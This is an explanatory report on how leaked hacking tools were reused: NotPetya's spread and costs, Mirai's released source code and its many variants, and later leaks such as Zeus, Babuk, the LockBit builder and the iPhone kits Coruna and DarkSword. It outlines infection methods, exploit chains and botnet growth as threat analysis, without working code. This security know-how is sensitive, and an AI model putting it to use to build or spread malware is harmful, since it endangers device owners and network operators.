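NotPetya spread inside networks using the leaked exploits EternalBlue and, as BlackBerry's *Threat Spotlight* (2017) reported, EternalRomance. It also spread by using Mimikatz, a tool already in wide circulation, to search computers' memory for administrators' passwords. Crosignani and colleagues mistakenly describe EternalBlue as the password tool.

The two methods together were worse than either alone. EternalBlue could reach only unpatched machines, but a stolen administrator's password could also open patched ones, so one neglected computer could expose a network that its owners had otherwise kept up to date. Because the malware also spread using stolen passwords, it is hard to say how much of the damage EternalBlue caused.

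NotPetya looked like a new version of Petya, ransomware from 2016 that encrypted the index a computer uses to find its files. It showed a similar demand for money, but its creators had not set it up to keep track of the decryption keys, so they could not have restored the data of victims who paid. They apparently never meant to, whereas WannaCry's software could decrypt files, though its creators handled payments badly. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that NotPetya's real purpose was to paralyse Ukraine's banks, companies and government.

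The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. None of them has stood trial, and neither has anyone charged over WannaCry.

### What NotPetya cost

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit directly. They found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia for which they also had data on customers and suppliers.

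| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $670 million | Production, research and sales stopped; it could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx (delivery) | $400 million | Its European business, TNT Express, was still working partly by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days |
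| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Its logistics chain broke down; restoring the networks cost $84 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Hospitals lost its dictation and transcription service |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Offices had no email for days; sales slipped into the next quarter |
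| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Its systems were not fully connected, which limited the damage |

The total is about $1.8 billion. It excludes Ukraine, where the damage was worst, and hospitals, government agencies and private companies. It also excludes the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain and the law firm DLA Piper because there was no usable data on their customers and suppliers.

People usually put the total damage at $10 billion, or at more than $10 billion in summaries such as the one from Aviatrix, a network security company. The figure comes from a White House assessment that Bossert, by then out of office, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in *Wired*. The losses that companies reported add up to less than a fifth of it. The missing Ukrainian losses could explain part of the gap, but the figure remains a rough indication of scale.

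Crosignani and colleagues also measured the effect on the companies' customers, which the companies' reports could not show. A medical equipment maker that shipped its goods with Maersk, for instance, could lose business even though NotPetya never touched its computers. They used a database of trading relationships to identify 233 such customers, and compared them with firms in the same industry, country and size group that had no link to the eight companies. If profits in both groups had moved together before June 2017 and then diverged, the attack was the likely cause.

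Profits in the two groups had moved together before the attack. Afterwards, the customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 per cent of their total assets compared with the other firms, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. In total, the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had reported. The researchers call this a conservative estimate because some firms in the comparison group may have had suppliers with unreported NotPetya infections. However, the margin of error is wide, and the data would also fit a fall close to zero or one nearly twice as large. Other ways of choosing the comparison firms gave similar results, with falls of between 1.0 and 1.5 per cent.

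The losses were concentrated among customers with few other suppliers. Those that already had five or more suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit lost no profit. Many of the others borrowed to get through the disruption, and banks charged them more because they had become riskier. Afterwards they were more likely than similar firms to find new suppliers and to drop the one that had been hit. The eight companies' own suppliers lost little, and the researchers found no effect on the customers' customers. Crosignani and colleagues published a later version of the study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023.

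The eight companies' losses and their customers' lost profits add up to $9.1 billion, which is probably close to the White House estimate only by coincidence. The total leaves out the victims in Ukraine, and the White House figure may not include customers' lost profits.

### Miners, Bad Rabbit and the testers' ports

Criminals also used the leaked exploits for less conspicuous attacks. Kulkarni and colleagues name three malware campaigns, Adylkuzz, Zealot and WannaMine, that spread with them and used victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency for the attackers. Mining suits this kind of reuse because it makes money from every machine without requiring anything from the owner, and a slow computer alarms people less than a ransom note. From September 2017, the criminals behind Retefe, malware that steals from online bank accounts, also used EternalBlue.

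Bad Rabbit, a ransomware outbreak in October 2017, also used tools from the April leak. It looked like the work of criminals, but a year later the British government attributed it to the GRU.

Penetration testers did most of the published porting. In February 2018 Sean Dillon, a researcher at RiskSense, changed EternalRomance and EternalChampion to work on every version of Windows since Windows 2000, and added them to Metasploit, a standard, well-maintained toolkit for testers. The March 2017 patch still stopped both exploits, but testers and criminals could now use Metasploit to attack almost any unpatched Windows machine without the Shadow Brokers' files.

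In October 2019 Rapid7 (2019), the company that runs Metasploit, added a module for DoublePulsar. It lets a user take control of a machine that already carries the backdoor or switch the backdoor off remotely. Rapid7 notes that few Metasploit modules are also useful for cleaning up after an attack.

| Date | Who | Kind of user | What they did with the leaked tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
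| April 2017 | Unidentified attackers | Unknown | Ran the exploits and DoublePulsar as they were | Access to machines |
| 9 May 2017 | RiskSense | Testers | Rebuilt EternalBlue as source code | Checking clients' systems |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry's authors | State (North Korea, according to the US) | Embedded EternalBlue and code from DoublePulsar | Ransom |
| 18 May 2017 | EternalRocks' author | Unknown | Packed seven tools into one worm | Access for later attacks |
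| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya's creators | State (Russia, according to the US and Britain) | Embedded EternalBlue and EternalRomance | Destroying data |
| 2017–2018 | Operators of Adylkuzz, Zealot and WannaMine | Criminals | Used leaked exploits to spread | Mining cryptocurrency |
| From September 2017 | Retefe's operators | Criminals | Embedded EternalBlue | Stealing from bank accounts |
| October 2017 | Bad Rabbit's creators | State (Russia, according to Britain) | Embedded tools from the April leak | Locking computers for ransom |
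| February 2018 | Sean Dillon of RiskSense | Tester | Ported EternalRomance and EternalChampion to more Windows versions | Security testing |
| October 2019 | Rapid7 | Testers | Wrote a module that controls DoublePulsar | Testing and removing the backdoor |

The table lists only reuse that somebody noticed and described, so it probably understates how often criminals used the tools. Reports of reuse can also be wrong. In May 2019 ransomware froze thousands of computers belonging to the city of Baltimore, and the New York Times reported that EternalBlue had helped it spread. Nicole Perlroth, one of the reporters, acknowledged in a 2021 book that it had not. By 2019 EternalBlue was so well known that people could suspect it in almost any attack on old Windows machines, and only an analysis of the malware could confirm or rule it out.

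## Variants: what others built from Mirai's source code

Most people who reused the NSA's tools had only the compiled programs. Mirai's source code was public, so people could use it unchanged, change any part of it or copy parts of it into other malware. In August 2026, almost ten years after the release, researchers were still finding new malware that contained its code.

### How Mirai took over devices

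Mirai looked for devices that accepted logins through Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a device with typed commands. Each infected device contacted internet addresses at random but skipped those on a built-in list. Famera, Hilger and colleagues found in *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) that the list covered the US Department of Defense, the US Postal Service, General Electric and Hewlett-Packard.

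When a device answered, Mirai tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62 username and password pairs. Many of the pairs were the factory settings of particular cameras, video recorders and routers. A device that none of the ten logins opened was still at risk, because every other infected device was trying logins too.

If a login worked, the infected device sent the victim's address, username and password to the attacker's report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, identified the victim's processor and installed the version of Mirai built for it. Once running, Mirai deleted its own file, disguised its name in the list of running programs, and shut down rival malware and the remote login services. The device began scanning for new victims while it waited for orders from the command server. Each order specified a target, a duration and one of ten ways of flooding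 the target with traffic.

Antonakakis and colleagues describe Mirai as an evolution of Bashlite, older malware that also guessed default logins but had only six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's developers added logins for more kinds of device and made scanning faster by sending probes without keeping track of each one.

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016, after about two hours of scanning from a single internet address. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning for others to infect, and after 20 hours Mirai had infected about 65,000. The number of infections at first doubled roughly every 75 minutes, compared with every nine minutes for the Windows worm Blaster. The researchers suggest that weak devices, inefficient password guessing or a slow loader limited Mirai's growth.

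The original Mirai botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices through September. The later peak of about 600,000 was the total for all the versions that other people were running by then. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5 per cent of infections in September, and half the targets that the researchers later recorded were in the United States.

The first famous target was OVH, a large European web host, which reported attacks of about one terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second from 145,000 devices. On 21 September Mirai hit KrebsOnSecurity with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average size of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. Akamai stopped protecting the site, and Krebs moved it to a Google service that shields news sites. Google later compared the addresses in a follow-up attack with those the researchers had seen scanning for victims that day, and 96 per cent matched.

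### The authors and the release

Paras Jha, a college student, created Mirai with Josiah White and Dalton Norman. Jha and White ran Protraf Solutions, a company that sold protection against DDoS attacks. Famera and colleagues trace the malware to the business of hosting servers for the video game Minecraft, where a popular one could earn more than $100,000 over the summer. Jha wanted to knock rival servers offline so their customers would come to his. OVH's founder said the company's attackers were aiming at Minecraft servers, which fits this account. Renting out the botnet also brought in money, and Jha told a friend that a paying customer had ordered the attack on Krebs.

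Jha posted the code on 30 September, nine days after that attack. He said he was retiring, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* reports that the creators wanted to hide among other users of the code as law enforcement closed in, much as Krebs had suspected. The timing supports this, since the attack on Krebs's site had drawn the FBI's attention.

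If Jha hoped to hide, the release gained him little time. Krebs spent hundreds of hours on the case and publicly identified him in January 2017. The release did more to protect the people who used the code later. Bursztein, who worked with Antonakakis on the 2017 study of Mirai, writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that once several groups were running Mirai, it became much harder to tell who was behind an attack and why.

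### The 2017 study

The researchers could recognise Mirai's scanning because its code copied each probe's destination address into a field that normally holds a random number. This would happen by chance about once in 4.3 billion probes.

The researchers watched 4.7 million internet addresses from July 2016 to February 2017 and recorded 116.2 billion probes with this mark. Chance alone would have produced about 86. The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because internet providers keep giving home connections new addresses. The researchers therefore estimated the botnet's size by counting the devices scanning at the start of each hour. This method would have missed any variant whose author had removed the shortcut.

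To study the code, the researchers set up decoys that posed as vulnerable devices and saved whatever attackers installed on them. They also gathered files from Akamai's decoys and from VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, for a total of 1,028 distinct Mirai samples. They extracted the login lists and command server addresses from the samples built for the three most common types of processor, which made up about three-quarters of the total.

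The researchers then grouped command servers that had shared a domain name or an internet address, and found 33 groups with no names or addresses in common. They estimated the relative size of each group's botnet from a large US internet provider's records of domain name lookups, because an infected device had to look up its command server's domain name before contacting the server.

Only three of the 33 groups were large. The group that attacked the internet company Dyn drew 61,440 lookups on its busiest day, compared with 58,335 for Jha's original botnet and 36,378 for a third group. The next largest drew fewer than 10,000.

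The number of operators was probably below 33. Bursztein notes that some groups attacked the same Minecraft servers, which suggests that one person ran several groups. Other groups attacked each other. Of the 484 command server addresses that sent attack orders, 47 were also targets of Mirai attacks.

Mirai's authors were already changing it before the release. In 24 samples from August and September 2016, the researchers saw them add passwords, hide the running program and replace the command server's fixed address with a domain name, which is easier to redirect to a new server. After the release, many people were changing the code at once. Between 2 November 2016 and 28 February 2017, the researchers found 48 new login lists. The released code contained 46 different passwords, and all the samples together contained 371. Most of the lists were versions of the released one, altered in different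 ways.

Some operators added ways to infect devices without guessing passwords. In late November one variant broke into home routers through the system that internet providers use to manage them remotely, and accidentally knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. Its author, Daniel Kaye, admitted in court that he had wanted to control the routers quietly and use them for DDoS attacks.

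Kaye also said that an internet provider in Liberia had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. One competitor was Lonestar Cell, which Mirai hit 616 times, more than any other victim. The study had already assigned those attacks to a group separate from Jha's, so his confession confirmed that its method had worked in at least one case.

Besides changing how Mirai infected devices, the same group added a feature that generated new domain names for the command server, though it did not last. Its version also stopped avoiding the US Department of Defense's IP addresses.

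### A large botnet without new code

On 21 October 2016, three weeks after the source code's release, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, which translated other companies' domain names into internet addresses. Users had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. The attackers were probably targeting gaming services, since the addresses they flooded at Dyn handled names for Sony's PlayStation network and they attacked other gaming companies the same day.

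Antonakakis and colleagues found no sign that the group behind this attack had changed the code, yet it drew more lookups than any other group, including Jha's. Another group kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of 33, so extra programming did not guarantee success. Within weeks of the release, people with no evident programming ability could run a botnet as large as the original.

This finding is limited because the lookups came from one American provider, although most infected devices were in other countries, and the researchers could see changes only in the samples they had caught. But the attack on Dyn showed that the group's botnet was powerful. About 71 per cent of the addresses in a sample from that attack had also been scanning for Mirai, so other devices may have taken part.

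### What counts as a variant

A program is a variant of Mirai if its maker started from Mirai's code, kept that code as the framework of the new program, and changed something that affects what the program does.

Changing the command server's address does not pass this test, because every new operator has to do that and the program otherwise behaves as before. The botnet that attacked Dyn therefore seems to have run a copy of Mirai, not a variant. Famera and colleagues use "variant" more broadly, for programs that share Mirai's source code, often with added features, and have different operators. By their definition, the Dyn botnet would count as a variant. Their definition is useful for tracking operators, while the narrower test is useful for tracking changes to the code.

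A new login list or a new exploit passes because it changes which devices the program can infect, even though the list may take only minutes to write. A program that adds one Mirai module to a different framework does not pass, although it reuses the released code.

### Where the figure of 116 comes from

Recent articles often say that there are 116 variants of Mirai. The number comes from two researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and is eight years old.

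Liu and Wang (2018), in *How many Mirai variants are there?*, counted 116 different names in 21,108 samples from the period up to October 2018. Each name is a word the malware's author chose for one of the commands Mirai runs during infection. The original word was MIRAI, and later authors replaced it with words such as SORA, OWARI or MASUTA. Liu and Wang consider these names a poor way to classify the malware because samples with the same name can differ greatly, some authors used the names of unrelated botnets, and some samples have no name.

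They tried other methods, there and in an earlier paper, Liu and Wang (2018), *Tracking Mirai variants*, and got very different answers.

| How the researchers grouped the samples | Samples from the period up to | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| By the author's chosen name | October 2018 | 116 |
| By the key that hides the program's settings | October 2018 | 49 |
| By the set of attack methods | October 2018 | 206 |
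| By name and key together | May 2018 | 92 |
| By the set of attack methods | May 2018 | 126 |

The name IZ1H9 covered 709 samples with 26 different sets of attack methods. Samples named Cult, OWARI and JOSHO, however, shared a key and a command server and had similar settings, so they probably came from the same people. Some of the growth from 126 to 206 sets may come from finer sorting, because the researchers had identified 43 versions of individual attack functions in May and 82 by October.

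In a 2018 conference talk, *How many Mirai variants are there?*, Qu and Wang counted 116 branches. The talk's web page shows a 2023 date beneath the heading for the 2018 conference, which may be why Pulsedive's 2026 overview, *The Operations of the Swarm*, dates the talk to 2023. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* then reported that there are "now" 116 branches. No comparable count covers the years since 2018. The 2018 count also included only samples for two types of processor, though malware authors usually build the same code for several.

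### Hajime, Mozi and the tracing of descent

Researchers disagree about whether the botnets Hajime and Mozi descend from Mirai. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, call them descendants because both use Mirai's code for guessing Telnet passwords. Liu and Wang say that Hajime "only borrowed ideas or code", unlike most of the botnets that followed Mirai, which were exact descendants.

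Böck and colleagues tracked the Hajime and Mozi botnets for more than eight months and found that only 0.8 per cent of the infected addresses appeared in both. Hajime had ten ways of breaking into devices and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four, including password guessing. The researchers suspect that the operators avoided each other's methods so they wouldn't compete for the same devices.

Infected devices in both botnets pass orders to one another through the network that BitTorrent users rely on to share files. Seizing a command server can leave a Mirai botnet without orders, but it would not stop either of these botnets because they have no such server. Mozi also survives a restart, which Mirai did not. Under the test above, both botnets are therefore separate programs with a module from Mirai.

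Analysts usually settle such questions by reading code, which is slow. In *MalTree*, Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026) automated part of the work with methods biologists use to build family trees of species. They ran 103,883 samples from 538 malware families in a controlled environment and turned each sample's structure, behaviour and memory contents into a list of numbers. The method treats samples with similar numbers as close relatives and joins them into a tree.

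To test the tree, the researchers used it to predict which of two neighbouring samples had appeared earlier, then checked the predictions against the dates the samples were first submitted to VirusTotal. The predictions were right for 87 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The tree shows five descendants of Mirai: Okiru, MooBot (also written Moobot), Bashlite, Gafgyt and RapperBot. The researchers then compared the names of the functions in four of these programs with those in Mirai, and the results show how many kinds of relationship the word "descendant" can hide:

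- Okiru is a clear variant. It shares most of its function names with Mirai, and its few additions fit its purpose of infecting devices with another type of processor.
- MooBot is a variant too, though its overall overlap with Mirai is tiny because its makers compiled it differently. It contains 14 of the 37 functions the researchers looked for, including Mirai's whole set of attack functions, and its makers built new attacks on top.
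- Bashlite shares Mirai's functions for scanning and for killing rival malware but none of its attack code. Amalan and colleagues explain this by saying that Mirai's authors borrowed the scanner from Bashlite.
- Gafgyt has its own style of function names, which suggests a parallel line of development.

If Mirai's authors borrowed from Bashlite, the tree has that relationship backwards. Its labels are also a problem, because Antonakakis and colleagues treat Bashlite and Gafgyt as two names for the same family. The tree also links Mirai, more distantly, to unrelated malware such as Conti and Turla. It gives every program a single line of ancestors, but malware authors often copy from several sources, as Amalan and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the tree to find possible relationships and confirming them with other evidence.

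### From Satori to Kimwolf

Early variants spread mostly by guessing passwords, but from the end of 2017 more variants spread through published exploits, according to *New Mirai Variant Adds 8 New Exploits, Targets Additional IoT Devices* by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Satori, which appeared in December 2017, spread much faster than Mirai. It used two exploits, one for Huawei routers and one for devices with software from the chip maker Realtek. Famera and colleagues report that it infected 280,000 devices in its first 12 hours, whereas Mirai took 20 hours to infect 65,000, and that Satori peaked at almost 700,000. Pulsedive puts the number at more than 260,000 routers shortly after Satori's discovery.

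Mukashi, a variant from 2020, attacked Zyxel storage devices. Famera and colleagues write that it made more than a hundred million of them vulnerable, but that is the number of Zyxel devices in use, not the number infected. The operators of another variant, Moobot, used it in DDoS attacks on government and business organisations in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2022.

By 2025 malware authors were combining many exploits in one program. ThaiCERT's *The Return of “Gayfemboy” Botnet Exploiting IoT Vulnerabilities Worldwide* (2025) describes a Mirai variant that used more than 20 vulnerabilities, some of them zero-days. Malware authors also built on one another's changes. Techzine reported that ShadowV2, a small botnet, closely resembles LZRD, a Mirai variant.

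The largest botnets descended from Mirai are Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf. Aisuru had an estimated one to four million infected devices, according to heise online's *New DDoS peak value*, and its operators attacked Krebs's website, which Mirai had hit nine years earlier. Kimwolf adapted Aisuru's attack functions to Android devices such as smart televisions and infected about two million of them. It spread quickly through residential proxies, services that route other people's traffic through home internet connections. The operators sold access to the infected devices on Discord and Telegram.

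The attacks grew quickly during 2025. In May the largest on record was 7.3 terabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. Cloudflare, which protects websites against such attacks, recorded one of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru in the third quarter. In November an attack linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to Paganini's *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (2026). It lasted only 35 seconds but was about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on KrebsOnSecurity.

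More devices explain part of the increase. Even four million devices, the upper estimate for Aisuru, would be only 13 to 20 times as many as Mirai had in September 2016. The rest must come from each device sending more traffic, because of faster connections, more powerful hardware or better attack code.

It is also unclear how much of Aisuru is still Mirai code. Pulsedive and Hackread both call it a Mirai-based botnet, but neither compares the code. An attack in 2025 could have been so large mainly because of new work by Aisuru's developers, even if they started from Jha's files.

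### New malware in 2026

In March 2026 authorities acted against the servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, but Mirai's code remained in use elsewhere. Cloudflare (2026) reports that the traffic it classified as Mirai peaked in August at 57.23 petabytes (57.23 million gigabytes). It says this was 46.5 per cent of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked in the third quarter. The quarter's longest continuous Mirai attack lasted more than two days.

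Cloudflare names Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot among the new variants. Dysphoria's operators store their servers' addresses in blockchain records and can update the records when somebody blocks a server, according to *Large scale activity of Dysphoria botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team. A version from June had apparently dropped DDoS attacks. If Dysphoria does descend from Mirai, that version had lost the function Jha and his partners built Mirai to perform.

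Evooo1Bot is more clearly linked to Mirai, since it reuses the attack code from Mirai's public source, according to the security company Fortinet, which described it in August 2026. Its makers added 28 remote commands, encrypted communication with the command server and a tool for stealing logins. They also added a proxy module that lets an attacker route traffic through the infected device to hide its origin or reach other machines on the victim's network. Infosecurity Magazine lists ten vulnerabilities that Evooo1Bot's operators tried to exploit. The oldest dates from 2007, nine years before Mirai, and the newest from 2025.

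Whether Evooo1Bot is a variant depends on how much of Mirai's framework remains. Fortinet says the malware "extends the original framework" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *New Mirai-Based Evooo1Bot Botnet Targets Linux Devices*). By that description it is a variant, though much of what makes it dangerous is new.

TuxBot, which Unit 42 also analysed in 2026, is harder to classify because its developer assembled it from several sources with the help of a large language model. Unit 42 obtained the complete source code, which contains about 92 ways of attacking a target. Of these, 30 come from the Mirai codebase, 12 are named after Aisuru and eight after Wuhan, an otherwise unknown botnet. TuxBot has 1,496 login pairs for guessing Telnet passwords, compared with Mirai's 62, and its developer could build it for 17 types of processor.

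TuxBot's compiled program contains the attack methods it inherited from Mirai but never uses them. Whichever method an operator selects, TuxBot runs one of six newer functions instead. Someone who only watched its attacks would therefore see none of Mirai's methods, though a code comparison would show that TuxBot descends from Mirai.

The language model left traces throughout the code. Comments in the files record its reasoning, including doubts about whether it remembered code it had written earlier. The developer never removed a warning, repeated in about 60 files, that the code is only for education and authorised research. In one place the comments name a strong method for protecting passwords, but the code uses a weaker one and formats the result to look like the stronger method's output.

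Unit 42 estimates that about 70 per cent of the program works. It can scan for devices, guess passwords, receive commands and launch attacks, but three of its four sets of exploits fail. One set fails because the tool that packages the exploits and the component that loads them use different file formats. The developer evidently did not check the model's work, and a manual review would have caught these errors.

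But the model also seems to have let a developer who may have worked alone combine code from several botnets and build a control panel for renting out attacks. Unit 42's researchers repaired several of the broken features with a few requests to a language model. They think the developer has probably done the same, because six newer samples appeared in April 2026.

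## Which leaked tools spread: cases from Zeus to DarkSword

EternalBlue and Mirai are well known because many people reused them, so they cannot show what usually happens when a hacking tool leaks. Other tools leaked since 2011 had more varied results. Criminals built on some for years, while only a few groups are known to have used others.

### Zeus and Citadel

Zeus, which stole online banking logins from Windows computers, appeared in 2007, and criminals paid its author thousands of dollars for a copy. After its source code leaked in 2011, criminals could get it for free, and several groups built their own malware from it. One example was Citadel, whose operators stole more than $500 million from bank accounts, according to *On the Reverse Engineering of the Citadel Botnet* (Rahimian, Ziarati and colleagues, 2014).

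To measure the overlap, the researchers split the compiled Zeus and Citadel programs into functions, small blocks of code that each do one job, and searched for exact and near matches. A second tool compared Citadel's functions with open-source code published online. The researchers describe the portion of Citadel shared with Zeus as significant. Analysts who already understood Zeus could therefore skip the shared functions and study only the new ones.

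Citadel's developers improved on Zeus. Analysts could easily find and download the file that controlled a Zeus infection, but Citadel kept the address of its own file encrypted until the program was running. Citadel could also record video on a victim's computer and extort money from its owner.

The leak saved these developers a great deal of work. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, studied the source code of 456 malware samples and counted 61,752 lines in Zeus. By a standard formula for estimating software development effort, writing that much code would take about ten people 18 months. The formula probably overstates the effort, since Zeus is usually credited to one main developer, but anyone who started from the leaked files skipped most of it. KINS, another descendant of Zeus, had 89,460 lines.

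### Hacking Team and the CIA's Vault 7

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, documents and source code. The files included an exploit for a flaw in Adobe Flash, which most web browsers then used to play video. Adobe had not known about the flaw. By the time it published a patch on 8 July, the developers of several exploit kits (programs that criminals rent to attack visitors to a website) had added the exploit to their products.

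The surveillance software in the same leak spread much less. In 2017 the security company F-Secure reported that a group it called Callisto had emailed Hacking Team's spyware to people working on foreign and security policy. In 2020 Kaspersky, another security company, found that spies had used Hacking Team's code to hide malware in the firmware that starts a computer. Everyone who downloaded the files got both parts, but only the part that criminals could immediately use against millions of browsers spread widely.

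WikiLeaks began publishing the leak it called Vault 7 on 7 March 2017, with 8,761 documents and files from the CIA's hacking unit. They described tools for breaking into iPhones, Android phones, Windows computers and a Samsung television, which could be turned into a hidden microphone. WikiLeaks held back the code of working attack tools and mostly published manuals over the following months.

The documents still revealed a flaw that let an attacker take over more than 300 models of Cisco network switches. Cisco found it by searching the documents for references to its products. The company announced the flaw ten days after the leak, but an independent researcher published a working exploit in April, and Cisco did not release a patch until May.

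In November 2017 WikiLeaks published the source code of one CIA tool, Hive, which disguised the traffic between infected machines and the agency's servers. Nearly five years later, researchers at Qihoo 360 found a modified version in use. The Shadow Brokers published the NSA exploit EternalBlue five weeks after the first Vault 7 documents appeared, and two worms had used it within eleven weeks of its release. Both leaks came from American intelligence agencies and attracted enormous attention. The main difference was that the NSA's files included working exploits.

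### Babuk and the LockBit builder

In September 2021, someone who claimed to belong to the Babuk gang posted the complete source code of its ransomware on a Russian-language forum. The code included a version for ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual servers on one physical machine, so an attacker could stop dozens of servers by encrypting one machine.

In May 2023 the security company SentinelOne counted ten ransomware families that had built their ESXi versions on Babuk's code, most of which had appeared since mid-2022. It suggested that the leak had let gangs attack these systems without the expertise to write such a program. The count covers only one of Babuk's versions, so it is a minimum.

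A year after the Babuk leak, somebody published the builder for LockBit 3.0, then the most active ransomware. A builder is a program that produces finished ransomware and the matching decryption tool from a short settings file. Users need no programming skill and never see the source code. A gang calling itself Bl00dy was using the builder within days.

Kaspersky later collected 396 different LockBit samples and concluded that 312 came from the leaked builder. The ransom notes in 77 of the 396 did not mention LockBit, which suggests that unrelated criminals made those samples. Many samples used the builder's default settings with hardly any changes.

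The numbers for Babuk and LockBit measure different things. Each of SentinelOne's ten Babuk families is a separate line of development, probably with its own operators, whereas one gang can produce a hundred LockBit samples in an afternoon. The 312 LockBit samples show heavy use of the builder, but not how many people used it.

### Coruna's three users

The exploit kit Coruna spread without anyone publishing it. It attacked iPhones when their owners opened a web page, using several exploits to get past Apple's protections. The first took control of the part of the browser that displays the page. Others bypassed a check that stops attackers from redirecting a program and escaped the sandbox that separates the browser from the rest of the phone. The last ones attacked the kernel and its remaining protections.

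Such a sequence is called an exploit chain, and it fails if any one of its exploits fails. Different iPhone models and software versions require different exploits, so the kit first identified the phone and then loaded the ones that suited it. Its 23 exploits formed five complete chains, which together worked on iPhone software released over more than four years.

In February 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a surveillance company's customer using Coruna to break into the browser through a flaw that Apple had patched in January 2024. This first known user was already attacking people who had not updated their phones for a year.

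That summer, a suspected Russian group planted the kit on Ukrainian websites and used the same exploits, but only against selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals in China had the kit, and they attacked anyone who visited their fake financial websites with a vulnerable iPhone.

The criminals kept the kit's exploits but replaced the software it installed afterwards. Their version searched saved images for QR codes and notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", and could load modules for 18 cryptocurrency apps. Its log messages are in Chinese, and Google's researchers think a language model may have written some of its comments. The comments in the exploits are in native English. The criminals once put a debugging version online by mistake, which exposed every exploit and its code name.

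Several people have traced the Coruna kit to the United States. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. Peter Williams, who was convicted of selling exploits to a Russian broker, ran Trenchant, but nobody has shown publicly that he sold Coruna.

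Kaspersky compared Coruna with Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that it uncovered in 2023 after finding infections among its own staff. Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both, IT-Online reports. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and the author developed two others after Kaspersky made the campaign public. The code also supports processors that Apple released late in 2023. This evidence is consistent with one team maintaining the kit for years, but it doesn't show how the kit left that team.

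### DarkSword before the leak

DarkSword, a second iPhone kit, already had several users when someone published it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a single exploit chain that used six vulnerabilities, three of them exploited as zero-days, and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7.

| When first seen | User | Targets | What the user installed |
|---|---|---|---|
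| Early November 2025 | Unidentified group | Visitors to a fake Snapchat site in Saudi Arabia | A backdoor that could record through the microphone |
| Late November 2025 | Customer of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company | People in Turkey | A different backdoor |
| December 2025 | The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Visitors to Ukrainian websites | A program that copied messages, passwords and files, then stopped |
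| January 2026 | Another PARS Defense customer | People in Malaysia | The PARS Defense backdoor |

All of them used nearly the same loader, the part that selects and fetches the exploits. Google's researchers think each user received a common base from DarkSword's developers and adapted it. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim and made them harder to read. The group in Saudi Arabia ran a version with a mistake that loaded the exploit for iOS 18.7 whatever iOS version the phone had.

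The Russian group's code sets a marker in the victim's browser, with a Russian comment beside it that means roughly "if uid is still needed, just install it". The programmer evidently didn't know whether the later stages needed the marker. The group could use the chain without fully understanding it, as APT31 had done with the NSA exploit it copied.

DarkSword was easy to pass on because its developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, the language that web pages use, whereas parts of Coruna were compiled programs. JavaScript needs no compiling, so people can directly edit and reuse the files that a website sends to a victim.

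Google reported the vulnerabilities to Apple late in 2025. Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3, and most of them earlier.

### DarkSword on GitHub and afterwards

In March 2026, less than a week after Google described the DarkSword kit, somebody posted a version of it on GitHub. TechRepublic's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* quotes iVerify co-founder Matthias Frielingsdorf, who said the files were "way too easy to repurpose". They were ordinary web files, and he thought anyone could copy them to a server and have them working "in a couple minutes to hours", according to 9to5Mac.

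The leaked copy probably came from the Russian group's websites. Frielingsdorf said that it shared infrastructure with the version iVerify had analysed, the one used in Ukraine. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) found in *Three lessons from DarkSword* that the leaked code worked up to iOS 18.6.2. The Russian group's version also lacked the support for iOS 18.7 that the other versions had. If the copy did come from those websites, the person who posted it may have needed no inside access, because the sites delivered the code to visitors.

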